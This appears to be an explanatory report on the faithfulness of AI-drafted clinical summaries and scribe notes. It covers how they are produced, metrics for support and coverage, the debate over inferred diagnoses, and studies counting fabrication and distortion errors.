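# Faithfulness to source documents in AI-written clinical summaries, and how it is overseen

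## Clinical summaries and how AI systems write them

In a clinical summary, a doctor condenses a consultation into a page of notes, or two weeks of hospital care into a few paragraphs. Whoever treats the patient next works largely from that summary. Many hospitals and clinics now use large language models (LLMs) to write first drafts. These programs generate text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. A draft is useful only if it is faithful to its source, the conversation or records it summarizes. It should include the important information from the source and nothing that the source does not support.

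Most of those records sit in an electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a hospital or practice keeps a patient's notes, laboratory results, medication lists, imaging reports and letters. Epic, the largest American supplier, holds 43.7% of the acute-care EHR market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The records have become too long for clinicians to read in the time they have. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing a single chart.

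### Three kinds of summary

A visit note records what the patient complained of during one consultation, what the clinician found and concluded, and what happens next. When AI drafts the note, the source is a recording of the conversation. The software that makes the recording and drafts the note is called an ambient scribe, though UK regulators call it ambient voice technology. The clinician who held the consultation reads the draft first. Colleagues who continue the treatment and staff who code the visit for billing then use the note, as does the same clinician months later, who may remember little else about the visit.

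When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital produces a discharge summary for the family doctor or other clinician who takes over. That clinician uses it to decide which medicines to continue and which test results to follow up. Many of its sections follow a template, but the hospital course is a narrative of what happened during the stay, based on everything staff wrote in that time. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) assembled the notes from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical centre and counted 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay, after removing templated text.

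A chart summary condenses a patient's existing record for a clinician, who usually reads it before or during care. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*, Brad Fox, a physician at Epic, says the typical use is to catch up on what has happened since the last appointment, including care at other institutions. Other summaries have narrower purposes. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two that were piloted at Stanford. One was a pre-visit summary for an ear, nose and throat clinic, which drew symptoms, medications, imaging results and the reason for referral from one year of notes. The other was a summary of the shift for nurses. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a radiation oncology system that sends automated patient summaries to doctors, nurses and trainees so that they can prepare.

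How much clinicians want a summary depends on what they would otherwise have to write. CT Lin's notes from a conference session, *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (2026), describe a chart summary tool at Hartford. Use dropped quickly in outpatient clinics, but hospital teams were delighted because the tool drafted the hospital course for them. One session at a vendor's conference is weak evidence, but the contrast is plausible because the hospital teams had to write a document for someone else, while the clinic doctors only needed to be informed.

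### From conversation to visit note

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets last week because they made her dizzy. That information goes through seven steps before it reaches the next doctor who needs it.

The first is the audio, which captures only speech. If the doctor examines a rash without comment or reads a laboratory result silently, that information never enters the source. The microphone does pick up the patient's remark if she is close enough.

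Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript and assigns each sentence to a speaker. It can get the name of the drug wrong, omit the word "stopped", or attribute something the patient's husband said to the patient. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) warns that misinterpretation is a particular risk when either party's accent is unfamiliar to the system.

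In the third step, the software adds the transcript to a prompt, which normally includes a template with headings for the history, examination, assessment and plan. Clinicians can often adjust the template. Epic lets them change the structure of a note by voice, for instance by asking for the history as a bulleted list. The template affects the note's content as well as its layout. If it has a heading for current medications but none for recently stopped ones, the patient's remark has no obvious place. If it has a heading for something that didn't come up in the conversation, the software may make up content to put there.

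In the fourth step, the model writes the draft. It can wrongly list the tablets as current, leave out the dizziness, or add a dose change that nobody discussed. Some products also do other tasks in the same pass. Epic's scribe, for example, queues orders for the clinician to approve, so a mistake about a drug may appear in both the draft and the orders.

In the fifth step, the doctor checks the draft against her memory of the conversation, corrects it, and adds what the microphone could not pick up. She can also miss an error or introduce one. In the sixth step, she signs the draft, which makes it part of the record. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders co-signed by the UK medicines regulator, makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving scribe output before anyone relies on it for patient care.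 In Ontario, the medical technology body OntarioMD issued guidelines for manual review, but according to the Auditor General of Ontario, doctors did not have to confirm that review through a sign-off feature in the software.

In the seventh step, someone who was not in the room reads the note. An on-call doctor who sees the tablets on the list of current medicines has no particular reason to doubt the entry, and software that later processes the note has no particular basis for flagging it. The signed note is now part of the record that future chart summaries draw on, so a summary can repeat the error and still be completely faithful to its source documents.

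### From record to chart summary

The second pipeline starts from existing text rather than audio. The patient's record is usually too large and varied to give the model in full, so a person or a program has to choose which parts to include.

The clearest published description of that choice is for an early version of Epic's built-in summary, which Kahl and colleagues tested at UC San Diego Health in August and September 2024. The tool drew only on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, and users could pick notes from a list. Information recorded only elsewhere, such as in a nursing note or a table of laboratory values, could not appear in the summary. The tool sent the selected notes to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023, with one fixed prompt for every specialty, although an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different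 things in a chart.

The model's input limit further reduced the material it could summarize. The notes and the summary together had to fit within 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 English words. One physician complained that only two notes had fitted, and a summary of two notes can look as complete as one of twenty.

That limit is obsolete. ChatEHR, Stanford's in-house system for questioning a patient's record, can handle records of up to twenty million tokens, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Users still choose from a menu which data sources and time range to load. If the result is too long for the model, Shah and colleagues explain, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Splitting is risky because a suspected diagnosis may fall in one chunk and the test that ruled it out in another.

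Duke University's health system took a different approach with Scout, another in-house tool. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) describes a controlling model that plans the task, sends out searches for relevant laboratory results, medications and passages of notes, and writes the answer from what comes back. The answer can omit information that the searches miss or that falls outside the dates searched. Scout once offered an unlimited time window, which users chose for 31.7% of tasks in May 2026. By July, Duke had replaced it with a two-year window, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The median task over the unlimited window had cost $1.51 in model fees, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. Under the new limit, a summary can include an operation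 from 2019 only if someone mentioned it in the record within the past two years.

The model then writes its draft, in which it can invent, distort or omit information, as it can in a visit note. A doctor who edits a visit note can check it against her own memory of the consultation. The reader of a chart summary, however, has often not seen the record, and to check the summary properly he would have to do the reading it was meant to spare him. He may also never sign it, so a chart summary can inform a decision and then disappear from the screen without anyone having vouched for its content. Kahl and colleagues nonetheless regard the physician as responsible for verifying the summary and liable for acting on an error in it. The hospital course falls between the visit note and the chart summary, because a clinician signs it but, on a long stay, may have been present for only the last few days.

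Developers have tried to make checking easier with citations. Scout attaches one to each claim, and a click opens the passage behind it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero*, a similar tool, also links its responses to the underlying data. In Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening*, a Stanford interviewee says citations make that hospital's record summaries powerful because doctors can validate them and explore further. Gao and colleagues say the effect is to shift clinicians' work from gathering information to verifying it. In their trial, 20 clinical staff who were told to verify their work completed realistic record-based tasks in about 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 minutes without it. So checking need not take up all the time saved, at least among people who know they are in a trial. However, citations help clinicians check only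 what the summary includes, so they don't reveal missing facts.

### Scale of use in 2026

Most counts of use come from the companies and hospitals that run the tools. They measure different things, so they can't be added together, but they show use growing. Epic released its own scribe in February 2026 (Southwick, 2026, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*). At the time, the company said its chart summaries were being used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. By August, over 300 healthcare organisations were using these summaries, according to a Fierce Healthcare report of the chief executive's remarks at Epic's annual meeting.

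The hospital-built systems are smaller but better documented. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practitioners in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training, and summaries were the most common request. By July 2026 the system had more than 3,400 active users and more than 150,000 sessions, according to the Shah Lab. Yeh and colleagues counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks for Duke's Scout in the eleven months to early August 2026. Two-thirds of those users joined in the final 29 days, after Duke opened the tool to the whole health system.

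The best figures for US physicians in general come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which went out in January and February. In 2026, 28% of physicians reported using AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024, and 28% reported using it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21%. Rates are higher among enthusiastic adopters. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) gives results from 12 organisations that use Epic, where 54% of physicians used AI to draft visit notes and 30% of nurses used it to summarise shifts or hospital stays.

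Public bodies in Ontario and England have organised the spread of scribes. Ontario's Ministry of Health and its partners launched a scribe programme for primary care in spring 2025. Clinicians can buy approved products from 20 vendors through an arrangement that Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, set up that April. Participation is optional, and providers can still buy a scribe that is not on the approved list. In England, NHS England wrote in July 2026 that use was increasing, without giving a number, and announced national support that will begin with outpatient clinics. It expects the products to be used later for discharge summaries and for ordering medicines and tests.

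The two pipelines are also starting to merge. Abridge began as a scribe company, and Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* that it is now extending an assistant connected to the patient's chart across more than 300 health systems. When a scribe draws on the chart as well as the conversation, the clinician's memory of the visit covers only part of the source.

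### Why a summary is easier to check than an answer

A clinical summary is a source-grounded output (some researchers say context-grounded), which means that the documents supplied to the model determine its correct content. If a visit note lists blood pressure tablets as current, a reviewer can check this in a minute by searching the transcript, without any view on how to treat high blood pressure. A reviewer or another program can also split the summary into single claims and look for support for each one. By contrast, judging an LLM's answer to an open-ended question, such as which drug would suit a patient best, takes medical knowledge from outside the exchange, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

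This advantage is limited because the check shows only that the summary matches its source, and the source may be wrong, as the signed note was. The result also depends on which source the reviewer uses. A draft can match a faulty transcript word for word and still misreport the conversation, and a chart summary can be faithful to the two notes that fit in the model's input and still misrepresent the full record.

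Missing information is harder to check for than false information. Lin and colleagues explain that a summary contains a definite set of claims to verify, but there is no such list of what it left out. To find an omission, a reviewer has to go through the record, decide which facts are important enough to belong in the summary, and look for each of them. Deciding which facts belong requires clinical judgement, and clinicians do not always agree.

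## What it means for a summary to be faithful to its source

A single score cannot show whether a summary added something unsupported or left out something important, so faithfulness needs two measures:

Support = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Coverage = salient source facts present in the summary ÷ all salient source facts

A claim is one checkable statement, and a salient fact is one important enough to belong in the summary. A claim counts as supported only if something in the source backs it up; the absence of a contradiction is not enough. For example, a draft that mentions a clinic appointment nobody made may not contradict anything in the record. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI summaries of clinical trials, makes this distinction because a program can classify a sentence as logically consistent with a source even when the sentence did not come from it.

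### A worked example

Suppose a 71-year-old woman spends five days in hospital with pneumonia, and her doctors agree that twelve facts in her record belong in the discharge summary. An AI draft of the summary makes ten claims.

| Salient fact in the record | Claim in the AI draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She had a cough and fever for three days before admission | Same | Covered |
| An X-ray showed pneumonia in the right lung | Same | Covered |
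| A CT scan ruled out a blood clot in the lungs | Same | Covered |
| She received the antibiotic levofloxacin | Same | Covered |
| She needed oxygen for two days | Same | Covered |
| Her kidney function worsened on day two | Same | Covered |
| Her kidney function was improving when she left | Same | Covered |
| She went home with three more days of antibiotic tablets | Same | Covered |
| She is to pause ramipril, a blood pressure drug, until a repeat kidney test | She is to stop ramipril permanently | Distorted |
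| She is allergic to penicillin | None | Missing |
| The CT scan also showed a small nodule in the left lung | None | Missing |
| She needs another CT scan in three months | None | Missing |
| None | She has an appointment at the chest clinic in six weeks | Fabricated |

The record supports eight of the draft's ten claims, so support is 80%. The draft correctly states eight of the twelve salient facts, so coverage is 67%. The fabricated appointment lowers support, the three missing facts lower coverage, and the distortion about ramipril lowers both, because the draft contains a wrong claim and lacks the right one.

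Neither percentage measures how much harm the draft's errors could cause. A family doctor who relies on this draft might prescribe penicillin despite the patient's allergy, and might wrongly assume that the chest clinic knows about the patient and is following up. If the draft had included the allergy and left out the oxygen, coverage would still be 67%, but the draft would be much safer. The scores also depend on how finely a reviewer divides the text. Counting the cough and the fever separately raises support to 9 of 11 (82%) and coverage to 9 of 13 (69%), although the draft hasn't changed.

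A draft can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on the other. One containing only the first claim would have 100% support but 8% coverage, while one containing all twelve facts plus twelve invented claims would have 100% coverage but 50% support.

Real systems come close to the first extreme. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) describes software that builds summaries by copying sentences from the source, which ensures that its claims are supported. On 500 hospital courses it scored a perfect 1.000 for support and 0.146 for coverage, though both scores came from rough automated measures. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports a similar split for a system that writes histories of mental health patients. An LLM judge, which scored only the claims the summaries made, put all 52 summaries in the top band for faithfulness, but a separate comparison found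 that they left out about half of the medical concepts in the source. Some of the missing concepts may not have been important enough to include.

A common shortcut for listing the salient facts is to take them from a human-written summary. *TracSum* (2025), for example, splits a reference summary into single statements and calculates the share that follow from the AI's version. This works badly for discharge summaries. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 hospital admissions and found that only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries had support in the earlier notes given to the AI models. A model that reproduced every supported fact would still seem to have missed about four-fifths of the content.

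Dua and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 6,301 facts that had support. A general-purpose model from 2024 included 33% of them, and a medical model from the same year included 43%. However, 65.4% of the general model's claims were supported, compared with 63.5% of the medical model's, so a hospital choosing between the two on support alone would pick the one that left out more.

### Truth, quality and usefulness

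Suppose the penicillin allergy in the example is a mistake, based on a childhood rash that had another cause. A summary that lists the allergy is faithful to the record but wrong about the patient. One that leaves it out without saying so is closer to the truth but unfaithful, and its reader can't tell that anything was left out.

Some researchers combine faithfulness with medical accuracy. The scoring guide in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a claim as a hallucination if the input does not support it or if it is medically false. Under that rule, a summary that accurately repeats an impossible dose from the chart fails. The rule makes sense for a system that gives medical advice, but for a summary it does not distinguish the model's errors from errors in the record, which need different fixes. A faithful summary can still help a reader spot the bad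 dose if it identifies the source note and its date. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates and keep documented facts separate from generated interpretation.

Note quality is broader than faithfulness. Hospitals often measure note quality with rating scales that add up scores for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, evaluators used such a scale on 18 pairs of notes. AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on organisation and thoroughness but slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Eighteen pairs are too few to establish such a small difference in accuracy, but the totals show how good organisation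 can offset wrong content and give a note a higher overall score.

How useful a summary is depends on the reader. An anaesthetist who needs to know about allergies and past reactions may get little from a faithful account of a pneumonia. A summary's most useful content can also have no support in the source. Dua and colleagues note that the unsupported facts in physicians' summaries may come from decisions made at discharge or from conversations with the patient, which a model working only from earlier notes cannot access.

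### Four hard cases

It is best to check a claim in a summary against the whole record, because individual entries can conflict. Suppose an admission note lists a blood thinner as a current medicine, and the next day a pharmacist writes that the patient stopped taking it a month ago. If the pharmacist's entry clearly corrects the earlier one, the summary should give the correction. If nothing in the record settles the matter, the summary should say that the notes disagree. The method that Dua and colleagues used could accept both versions, because it splits long records into chunks and counts a fact as supported if any one chunk fully supports it. Handling such conflicts is difficult for software. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), which follows clinical researchers who used a language model to extract facts from charts, the problem of combining conflicting answers remained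 unresolved.

The second case is a finding that the clinician noticed but did not say aloud. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area. One felt a lump and told the patient that it was there and needed investigation. After the visit, the physician added to the note that the mass was large, immobile and fixed to the chest, which she "would never say" to the patient. The same physician described a visit about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a woman who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and the AI's note did not include it.

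Neither draft is unfaithful to the transcript under the definition. Coverage counts only facts in the source, so a visit note can score 100% and still lack the most important fact about the patient. A richer recording can fill some of these gaps. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had pharmacists record simulated interviews about patients' medicines through camera glasses. Compared with what a pharmacist would write down, the AI scribe made 358 omissions from the sound alone and 10 when it also had the video. It got the strength and form of the medicine right 28% of the time from the sound alone and 97% when it also had the video, since that information is often on the box. If the sound recording is the source, a strength that nobody read out is not an omission by the software, though the pharmacist still has to add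 it. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians describe filling gaps in the recording by saying aloud where a patient is pointing and narrating examinations as they perform them.

To catch a treatment that the clinician proposed and then retracted, a reviewer has to read past the first mention of it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a consultation in which the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that immobilises the thumb, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One note recorded "Thumb spica applied". A reviewer who searches the transcript for the splint will find it and may stop there, but the conversation as a whole does not support the claim. The claim is a distortion, because it turns an idea discarded in the source into completed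 care. Fox and colleagues could not place the error in any category of the published schemes for classifying scribe errors. Their evidence shows that it can happen, but not how often, since all the examples come from one consultation, written up by two of the products.

The last case is a diagnosis that the drugs imply but nobody wrote down. A chart lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, but never mentions diabetes. The patient probably has diabetes, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. A summary that lists the drug and notes that the chart gives no reason for it is safe under any standard. Listing type 2 diabetes is an inference, and such inferences are sometimes wrong. In the study by Menz and colleagues, the scribe recorded heartburn as the reason for a drug taken to protect the stomach during steroid treatment. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs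 clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". The record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place.

### The dispute over inference

Clinicians routinely make inferences like these, and some researchers think AI notes should get credit for them. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, who work for Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software, make the fullest argument in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026). They argue that writing a note requires interpretation, because the writer has to turn everyday language into medical terms and work out what the symptoms suggest. On this view, a test that counts every inference as an error would overstate the error rate and could lead developers to train useful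 reasoning out of their models.

A language model wrote a note from each of 100 anonymised transcripts from several specialties, and an LLM judge checked the same notes under two sets of instructions. When told to mark any claim that the conversation did not directly state, the judge found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge was told to accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. This was close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

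One of their consultations shows why the second approach is appealing. A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He takes ibuprofen almost every day, often without food, and his father had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The AI's note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. The first judge flagged both diagnoses, while the second accepted them. Most doctors would recognise the reasoning behind them, and if the note left them out, a later reader would have to work out why the doctor ordered the test.

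The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% does not measure the effect of inference alone, because when Vachhani and colleagues permitted inference they also gave their second judge a rule about synonyms, access to medical terminologies and an instruction to look for evidence in every section of the note. They do not report how many claims each change affected. Some of the first judge's objections were to translations that added no information. It objected to "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and to lisinopril because he had used its brand name, Zestril. Similarly, a clinician quoted in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* had asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". Many strict reviewers would accept such translations. The rule that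 Dua and colleagues used, for instance, allows any unambiguous paraphrase. A similar average also does not show that the judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims.

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) uses one of the strictest rules in print. A claim passes only if the document states it explicitly and unambiguously, and anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge fails. Taken literally, the rule would also reject a summary that replaced "Zestril" with its generic name, "lisinopril". But there are good reasons to be strict about diagnoses. Reviewers can apply the rule using only the two texts, so they should usually agree. Reviewers may disagree about which inferences are reasonable, and the wrong inferences about heartburn and diabetes control would have looked reasonable to anyone who had not checked the record.

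Readers also take a signed note as the clinician's own opinion. In the stomach pain consultation, the doctor told the patient they would need to do some tests, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease without "possible" or "likely". If the doctor signs it unchanged, a suspicion that the software inferred becomes an established diagnosis in the record. Piya and Beheshti describe a similar case. A scan had raised the possibility of a benign tumour and the pathology result was still pending, but the AI summary gave the benign tumour as the pending result.

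The more lenient standard allows claims that are harder to defend than the ulcer. The second judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persisted, which the doctor never suggested, though it may be good practice. The same note gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years. The transcript gives no age, and the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. Neither claim appears in the published comparison of the two judges' verdicts.

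A strict standard would not penalize a draft that lists the man's symptoms and tests but offers no assessment. Every statement in the draft would be supported, and it would lose no coverage because the doctor never stated a diagnosis for it to omit. A strict standard also produces false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed a dozen complaints about synonyms may also dismiss one about an invented drug.

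Fox and colleagues argue that neither standard has a special claim to be correct, and that an error rate means little without the rule used to count errors. The word "strict" can also mislead, because papers use it in opposite senses. Fox and colleagues' strict instruction sets a high bar for faulting the scribe, so reviewers are to dismiss an alleged error if the note made a justified clinical inference. Under Piya and Beheshti's strict standard, such an inference would count as an error.

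Much of the disagreement goes away if reviewers apply different standards to different kinds of claim. Translations into medical language and between drug names can count as supported. Claims that someone examined, advised or referred the patient need direct evidence, because usual practice doesn't show what happened in this case. Inferred diagnoses can be valuable, but the note should mark them as inferences for the clinician to confirm, and reviewers should count them separately. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's medicines regulator already treats these diagnoses differently, applying its medical device rules to scribes that generate diagnoses the clinician did not state. A separate count for the 100 notes in *Beyond Literal Summarization* would show how much of the 26-point drop came from accepting synonyms and how much from accepting conclusions that no doctor had stated.

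## Fabricated and distorted statements

False statements in a summary are either fabrications, which have no basis in the source, or distortions, which change the meaning of something in the source. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a scribe should infer an ulcer from a patient's symptoms, but they have much less room to disagree about a false statement, such as one that lists a drug the patient never took. A search of the transcript for a fabricated drug finds nothing, but a search can seem to confirm a distortion, as with the retracted thumb splint.

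In their audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found clear examples of fabrication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a clinician who trusted the note might withhold it. Another note reported that the symptoms disturbed the patient's sleep, though nobody had mentioned sleep.

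Distortions are easier to recognise when sorted by what they change. Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described the last example in this table, and the others come from Fox and colleagues.

| What changes | In the source | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness | The patient denied swelling and redness |
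| Severity | Sudden weight gain was a warning sign that called for urgent contact | Sudden weight gain was a reason to book a routine appointment |
| Drug name | Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | Cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Certainty | The clinician speculated about a medicine and the patient gave an ambiguous "yes" | The medicine was on a confirmed list of current medicines |
| Timing | The problem began "last December" | The problem began in December 2025, which conflicted with the patient's stated age |
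| Plan or completed act | The patient still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception | The clinic had performed the ECG that day |
| Who said it or whom it concerns | The transplant status of the patient's spouse | The transplant status of the patient |

One error can belong to several rows of the table. A patient recalled a diabetes blood test result of about 7.7%, but the note gave it as exactly 7.0%, changing both the number and the certainty. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. The note recorded that the clinician had given this advice during the visit, which turned a question into a completed act and credited it to the wrong doctor.

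Certainty is especially hard to judge. The example in the table appeared in notes from two of the scribes, and the AI models that reviewed the notes for Fox and colleagues dismissed it. An independent clinician who later saw both notes considered it an error in each.

### How often they occur

The most recent of the three main counts is by Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. In August 2026 they completed a census of errors in notes that the three scribes, which they call A, B and C, had written from 142 consultations. In 57 of these, UK clinicians saw actors playing patients; another 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, using different templates, and the others produced one each, for a total of 565.

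Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors twelve times, usually looking for one type at a time. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full transcript, with instructions to dismiss an alleged error if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

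That percentage covers every kind of failure, including omissions. Invented or wrong content accounted for 388 of the 618 findings. Separate searches tended to catch the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Most of the surviving findings appear to be real. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two clinicians also accepted all 13 dismissed candidates that the researchers mixed in. Either the models were very strict, or the clinicians tended to agree with any alleged error they were shown. With a more lenient instruction, the same model flagged nearly every note in a sample.

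Some of the errors reflect the study's set-up. The scribes had no patient records, so they could not look up a name or sex that the conversation left unclear. They also converted words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates by counting back from the day of the test. A scribe in a hospital would normally have the patient's identity and the date of the visit. Without the 93 findings about invented identities and the 44 about invented dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. This is not an estimate for scribes connected to patient records, which Fox and colleagues did not test, because access to records might also prevent other errors. The failure rate also varied with the consultations, from 43.4% for the UK recordings to 28.3% for the American visits.

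The other two counts relied on doctors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to compare AI notes with transcripts, sentence by sentence. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The reviewers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

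Although the rate was only 1.47%, the average note had 29 sentences, so there was roughly one major error for every five notes. Of the 191 errors, 82 were fabrications, 56 reversed a fact (for example, by denying a symptom the patient had), 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated.

The 1.47% figure is also an average over 18 experiments, most of them variations on a system under development. One rejected variation produced 54 of the 191 errors, so the average does not describe any single product. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Tortus, a scribe vendor, at the time.

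Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise the notes of 100 randomly selected patients who had gone home from the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each source was a single clinician's note, typically about 800 words long. Two trainee emergency physicians reviewed every summary. They found hallucinations, defined as information absent from the note, in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of GPT-3.5's. Statements that contradicted the note, which are closer to distortions, appeared in 10% of GPT-4's summaries and 36% of GPT-3.5's.

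Most of GPT-4's errors in that study were minor. A senior emergency physician rated their potential for harm on a scale from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Contradictions averaged 0.70 and hallucinations 0.42. Three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

Both GPT-4 studies used June 2023 versions of the model, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. The scribes wrote the census notes much more recently, in June and August 2026. However, Fox and colleagues had no version numbers for the products and could not link the results to particular language models.

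Evidence on named 2026 models comes from a different task, reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 averaged 2.95 fabrications per run, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.06 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 3.69. These models still fabricate, but reading a prescription into set fields differs from summarising a conversation or a hospital stay. None of these studies measures how often a named 2026 model fabricates or distorts statements in clinical summaries.

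### Where they occur

Errors in the plan are common, and they can be dangerous because other people act on the plan. Of the 48 hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries of the UCSF notes, 27 concerned follow-up, reasons to return to hospital or medication instructions. One summary included an instruction to follow up with rheumatology and neurology, though the note mentioned neither. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, major errors were most common in the plan, which also contained most of the reversed facts.

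The newer scribes also made mistakes about plans. In the census, 46 findings involved tests or treatments that the clinician had only proposed. One note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. All three products made such errors, and the models that graded severity rated 44 of the 46 as critical, meaning that they could plausibly affect treatment or safety. If a note records a proposed ECG as done, the next clinician may look for the result instead of arranging the test.

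Medicines and allergies made up the largest group in the census, with 111 findings from 33 consultations. These findings include missing information as well as false entries. One patient took ibuprofen for period pain, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg four times a day, half the intended maximum.

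Invented identities came next, with 93 findings. A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Errors this odd may be easy to spot, but clinicians have little reason to check a plausible name or date.

Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. The note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations, but they did not know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they could not calculate a rate.

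These invented examinations lie between fabrication and distortion. The patient may have described a rash, but no clinician saw it. A later reader would reasonably give the description more weight than a patient's account deserves. Measurements can be misattributed in the same way. One patient reported a home temperature of 37°C, and the note listed it as 13.7°C among the clinician's own measurements.

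### Speech recognition and inherited errors

The best-established cause of false statements is faulty speech recognition. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations. They transcribed both versions and gave each transcript to the same language model, with the same prompt and settings, so any difference between the resulting notes came from the noise.

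Steady background noise, such as traffic, increased the share of wrongly transcribed words by as little as 0.71 percentage points, but it nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6% with the original recordings. GPT-5.2 judged safety by comparing each note with a list of facts that physicians had checked.

A small error in a transcript can change the meaning of a sentence. A patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps, and pain that had been intense for two hours was recorded as lasting two days. Another transcript omitted "don't" from a patient's remark about not seeing a circular rash.

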